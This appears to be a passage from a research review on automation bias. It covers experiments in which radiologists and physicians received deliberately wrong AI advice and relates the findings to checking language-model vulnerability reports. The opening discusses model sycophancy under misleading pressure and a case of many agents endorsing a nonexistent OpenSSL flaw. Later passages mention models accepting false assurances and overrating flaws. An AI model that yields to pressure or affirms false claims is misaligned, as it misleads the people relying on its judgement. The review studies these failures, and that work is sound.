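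Training models to hold firm can also go too far. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model that never changes its answer makes no harmful reversals, but it also cannot be corrected. Some newer work therefore scores resistance to misleading pressure separately from acceptance of genuine corrections, as the benchmark SycoBench-600 does according to *AfriSyCo* (2026). In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with separate rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context and being correct, among others. This reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test that used a kind of pressure absent from the training. Making models larger won't necessarily solve the problem by itself, since Seo and colleagues found that larger models resisted wrong opinions better but were no better at recovering from their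 own errors.

Researchers can also have other models raise the objections, but the one first-hand account of this from vulnerability hunting is discouraging. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 model agents, some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to malformed ones. A single practical test disproved it. This is one anecdote, and the agents were agreeing with one another, not with a person, but it suggests that models can argue about a false claim at length and still accept it.

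## Experts in other professions given wrong advice on purpose

Medical researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice and counted how often they followed it, in many cases comparing beginners with specialists. Security has few experiments like this. Several of the medical experiments tested radiologists, whose work resembles vulnerability research in that both involve searching a lot of normal material for a few small faults.

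### Radiologists with a faulty assistant

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Gap in points |
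|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the system's suggestion was wrong. The three experience groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. Either those mammograms were easy, or the inexperienced radiologists were taking their answers from the system.

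The gap compares accuracy after wrong advice with accuracy after right advice, so it doesn't measure over-reliance, which is the accuracy lost compared with having no advice. In a hypothetical case where the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 45% correctly without advice and the very experienced 75%, over-reliance would be about 25 points for the inexperienced and 30 for the very experienced, so the experts would have lost more. If both groups would have rated 70% correctly without advice, the losses would be about 50 and 25 points. The experiment clearly shows that experts made fewer errors than beginners, but it doesn't show that wrong advice harmed them less.

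The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was also simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to what they believe is an AI's advice. It would be unusual for a real product to be right ten times in a row and then wrong in 30% of cases.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with a commercial AI product. The researchers had picked ten of the scans because the product had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. This table gives how often readers rated those places "certainly not present", the most confident correct answer:

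| Readers (three per group) | Alone | With the false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Under a year or so of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The groups started from nearly the same point, so the comparison is fair by any measure of over-reliance. The false findings lowered the beginners' scores by 40 points and did not lower the specialists' scores. This is some of the best evidence that expertise can protect people from wrong advice, though it rests on three specialists, and all the AI's errors were false alarms. Many of the readers trusted that the product's makers had tuned it to catch every aneurysm, and worried little about any it might miss.

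Even partly trained doctors can resist wrong advice when the evidence against it is plain. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 20 trainee radiologists who recommended the next step in 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with an estimated cancer risk, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for about half the readings. The ten early-stage trainees chose correctly in 77.3% of readings with a right estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. The ten advanced trainees, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3%, a difference of one reading out of 75.

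The advanced trainees were also good at telling when to distrust the estimates. They rated their confidence in the estimates from 1 to 5, and their median rating was 5 for the correct ones and 1 for the wrong ones. The early-stage trainees' median ratings were 4 and 3.

Surprisingly, these trainees were not swayed by the wrong advice, while the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were. The most likely reason is that the trainees had an easier task. They read descriptions of the images that GPT-4 Turbo wrote to fit a given diagnosis, so they did not have to interpret the images themselves. The wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, and the scoring treated neighbouring suspicion categories as equal. The trainees were in a similar position to a researcher in the buffer example who has the caller open and is given a claim that plainly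 contradicts it.

### Physicians with a language model

Language models give security researchers reasons as well as answers, whereas radiology software usually gives only a mark or a number. A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians on six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol. Half the physicians received sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

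*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians given sound advice with physicians whose advice contained errors in three of six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Part of that loss came from not having good advice, because the comparison group had a helpful model rather than no model.

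Every participant had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course didn't make them immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with, so it couldn't test this.

In a much larger experiment, physicians seemed to resist wrong advice from an AI. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs, and 623 members of the public to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a skin cancer. An AI gave its diagnosis, in some conditions with an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. When the AI was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the written explanation and 14.6 points without any explanation. The physicians' accuracy barely changed.

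But the physicians' accuracy could not fall far, because their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases before they saw the AI. The public started at 69.7% on a much easier question. A physician who followed bad advice from one wrong diagnosis to another would get the same score.

Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and found more "deferential" people among the students than among the physicians. They called people deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. This definition has a similar problem, because a less skilled group would have more people counted as deferential even if they were no more easily led. Each participant saw about two or three cases with a wrong AI diagnosis. Someone with an 11.5% chance of getting each one right would have a 0.885² = 78% chance of missing two, and a 0.885³ = 69% chance of missing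 three. So roughly seven physicians in ten would count as deferential even if they had ignored the AI. The study gives good evidence that fluent explanations mislead laypeople, but not much evidence about whether expertise protects doctors.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

Security researchers need separate evidence on what happens when a tool misses a flaw and when it reports one that isn't there. A study of ten mammography readers, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, gives figures for both kinds of AI error, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers first worked alone and six weeks later used a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas and scored each one.

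The readers relied too heavily on the product when it missed a cancer. On 14 such cases, their median detection rate fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the product. On 14 normal mammograms that the product had marked, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% alone. Language models showed a similar asymmetry when given false notes about code.

One explanation is that readers look closely at marked areas and less carefully at unmarked ones. Eye-tracking provides weak support for this. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the product and 0.47 without it, a small but statistically significant difference.

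Another possibility is that the readers called fewer things suspicious in the second round, which would both lower detection and raise the share of normal images cleared. They always used the AI in the second round, so practice or a change of mood could have contributed. The product's marks may also have reassured them. In one normal mammogram, the product scored three areas at only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged the image when working alone, and two did so after seeing those scores. The readers' results on cancers that the product had marked would help separate these explanations, since a general reluctance to flag anything should have lowered detection of those cancers too.

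The cancers went unflagged whichever explanation is right. Similarly, a code reviewer will pass a vulnerable function whether they assume it is safe because the tool gave no warning or have become more reluctant to raise an alarm.

### Training and experience

Aviation researchers studied these errors long before language models existed. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed that work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They explained the bias through attention. Okumura summarises their argument in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) as saying that people are most likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to attend to. If so, a security analyst with a full queue is at more risk than an equally skilled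 researcher who has set aside a day for one function.

The medical experiments mostly agree with the review if training about AI is considered separately from training in the subject itself. A course about AI did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from following bad advice, but training in the subject was associated with better resistance among the trainee radiologists and the neuroradiologists. The review implies only that experts are affected, not that they are affected as much as beginners.

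People who gain experience with a faulty tool may learn its errors. Vicente (2025) reports an experiment in which 86 medical students classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Some had help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. When the help stopped, they still made more errors on that type than students who had never had it. Similarly, a junior security researcher who wrongly learns from a model that certain length checks are sufficient might still believe it when working without the model. The participants were students learning an invented task, though, so an expert with years of contrary experience would probably be harder to mislead.

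Experts also anchor when no machine is involved. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and business students tour a house and value it using a packet of information. The asking price varied between packets, and both groups gave higher valuations when it was higher. Daniel Kahneman later put the effect at 41% of the difference between the asking prices for the agents and 48% for the students. The students tended to admit that the price had influenced them, while the agents denied it.

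An asking price carries some information, so moving an estimate towards it is partly justified, and a house has no correct value to check the estimate against. The agents' denials are more relevant to security work, because security staff who tell an interviewer that they verify everything may also sincerely believe it and be wrong.

### Committing to an answer first

If people go wrong because they start from the machine's answer, it may help to make them give their own answer first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. In one design, participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. In others, they had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation,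 but did not eliminate it. Participants disliked the designs, and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Xu and colleagues tested how physicians respond to deliberately wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, written when *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, reports that physicians deferred noticeably more to the AI when they saw its advice first. Zewe's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests making users offer a hypothesis before they see the AI's.

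The data are weaker than that. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, for physicians or for the public. The share of deferential physicians rose by at most 19 percentage points, among those who received language-model explanations. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, each condition had about 19 people, so the increase is three or four physicians. It also relies on the doubtful definition of deference. The two orders differed in more than timing, because people who saw the AI's advice first gave their final answer with it hidden, while those who answered first gave theirs with it on the screen.

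So the case for committing to a verdict first rests more on the food experiment and common sense than on trials with experts. The main drawback for a vulnerability researcher is time, since reaching an independent verdict on a function requires reading it. Another is that a researcher who has written down "safe" may then defend that verdict when the model's output correctly contradicts it, as did some of the people who ignored correct advice about phishing emails and network traffic. Writing down the reason as well ("`len` cannot exceed 256 because of line 40") might help by providing a specific claim that the researcher and the model can both check, though nobody has tested that on experts either.

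### Making the check cheap

The other remedy is to show people the machine's answer but make it easier to verify. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to follow, but not when the maze was easy or the explanation took as much work as the maze. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

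This accounts for some results that otherwise look contradictory. A layperson can't verify that a mole has an irregular border in the medically relevant sense, so the written explanation in the dermatology study made the advice more persuasive without giving laypeople a way to check it. To apply this remedy, whoever designs the explanation has to find something the user can check quickly, which may not exist for many questions.

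A simpler option is to tell people which outputs to check. Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to an article by the radiological society RSNA. In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested something close to the first idea. Seventy-two physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again planted serious errors, this time in the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light based on an average from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

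The physicians may have scored better by blindly obeying the red light rather than by judging the advice better, since a red light on a wrong answer is correct advice. The result also depends on the other models detecting the error. It is uncertain whether they would do so for code, because models often accept false assurances, and a group of agents once readily endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure had any effect.

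### What a security researcher can test

A security researcher who suspects a memory error can often check it the same afternoon, while a radiologist who suspects a tumour has to wait for more images or a biopsy. To test whether a 1,000-byte packet overflows `name`, the researcher can build the program with a tool that stops it at the first write outside a buffer, then send the packet. If the program stops at the write to `name`, that confirms the overflow, regardless of the researcher's earlier opinion or the model's answer.

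This weakens the implications of the false-alarm results for security. The beginners who mistook a harmless bend in an artery for a possible aneurysm had no quick way to learn that they were wrong. Neither did the three people who reported invented buffer overflows, since they could not run the programs. But failing to trigger a flaw is weaker evidence than triggering one, because the researcher may have sent the wrong input. A vague alarm ("this parser may be unsafe") is therefore harder to rule out than one that specifies a packet and a line of code.

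Running a test also helps only people who pay attention to the result. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed physicians treatment outcomes for groups of patients whom an AI had misclassified. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well in both groups, and in a second it did not work at all. The physicians trusted the classification instead of using the outcomes to overrule it. In the second experiment they did not even notice that the treatment was useless. A security researcher would probably do better with a memory error, because a crash is a much clearer signal than a success rate. Flaws that show up only as a slightly odd response, or once in many attempts, are closer to what the physicians faced.

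The mammography results of Dratsch and colleagues apply to bug severity ratings better than one might expect, because BI-RADS ratings are also graded judgements. A model that rates a real but minor bug "critical" makes the same kind of mistake, and a crash doesn't show which rating is right, because the bug will crash the program either way. A working exploit can show that a flaw is at least as serious as claimed, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the rating is too high. Anthropic's model often overrated real flaws, so the people who check its findings often have to make this judgement.

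Judgements that code is safe are the hardest to test because they cover every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years. Researchers use automated testing to sample the inputs most likely to cause trouble, but it can miss the bad input. They sometimes prove mathematically that a piece of code cannot go wrong, but this takes too much work for most software.

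The results on missed cancers therefore hold, as does the drop in accuracy among early-stage trainees, who chose correctly in 92% of malignant cases when the risk estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong. If anything, these results understate the problem for security. The experimenters made errors common. In both physician trials, three of the six recommendations were wrong, whereas about nine in ten of the serious findings that outside firms checked for Anthropic were real. People who rarely find mistakes in a tool's output have less reason to keep checking it. Radiologists also sometimes learn of a missed cancer because the patient comes back, but a security researcher may never hear about a missed flaw.
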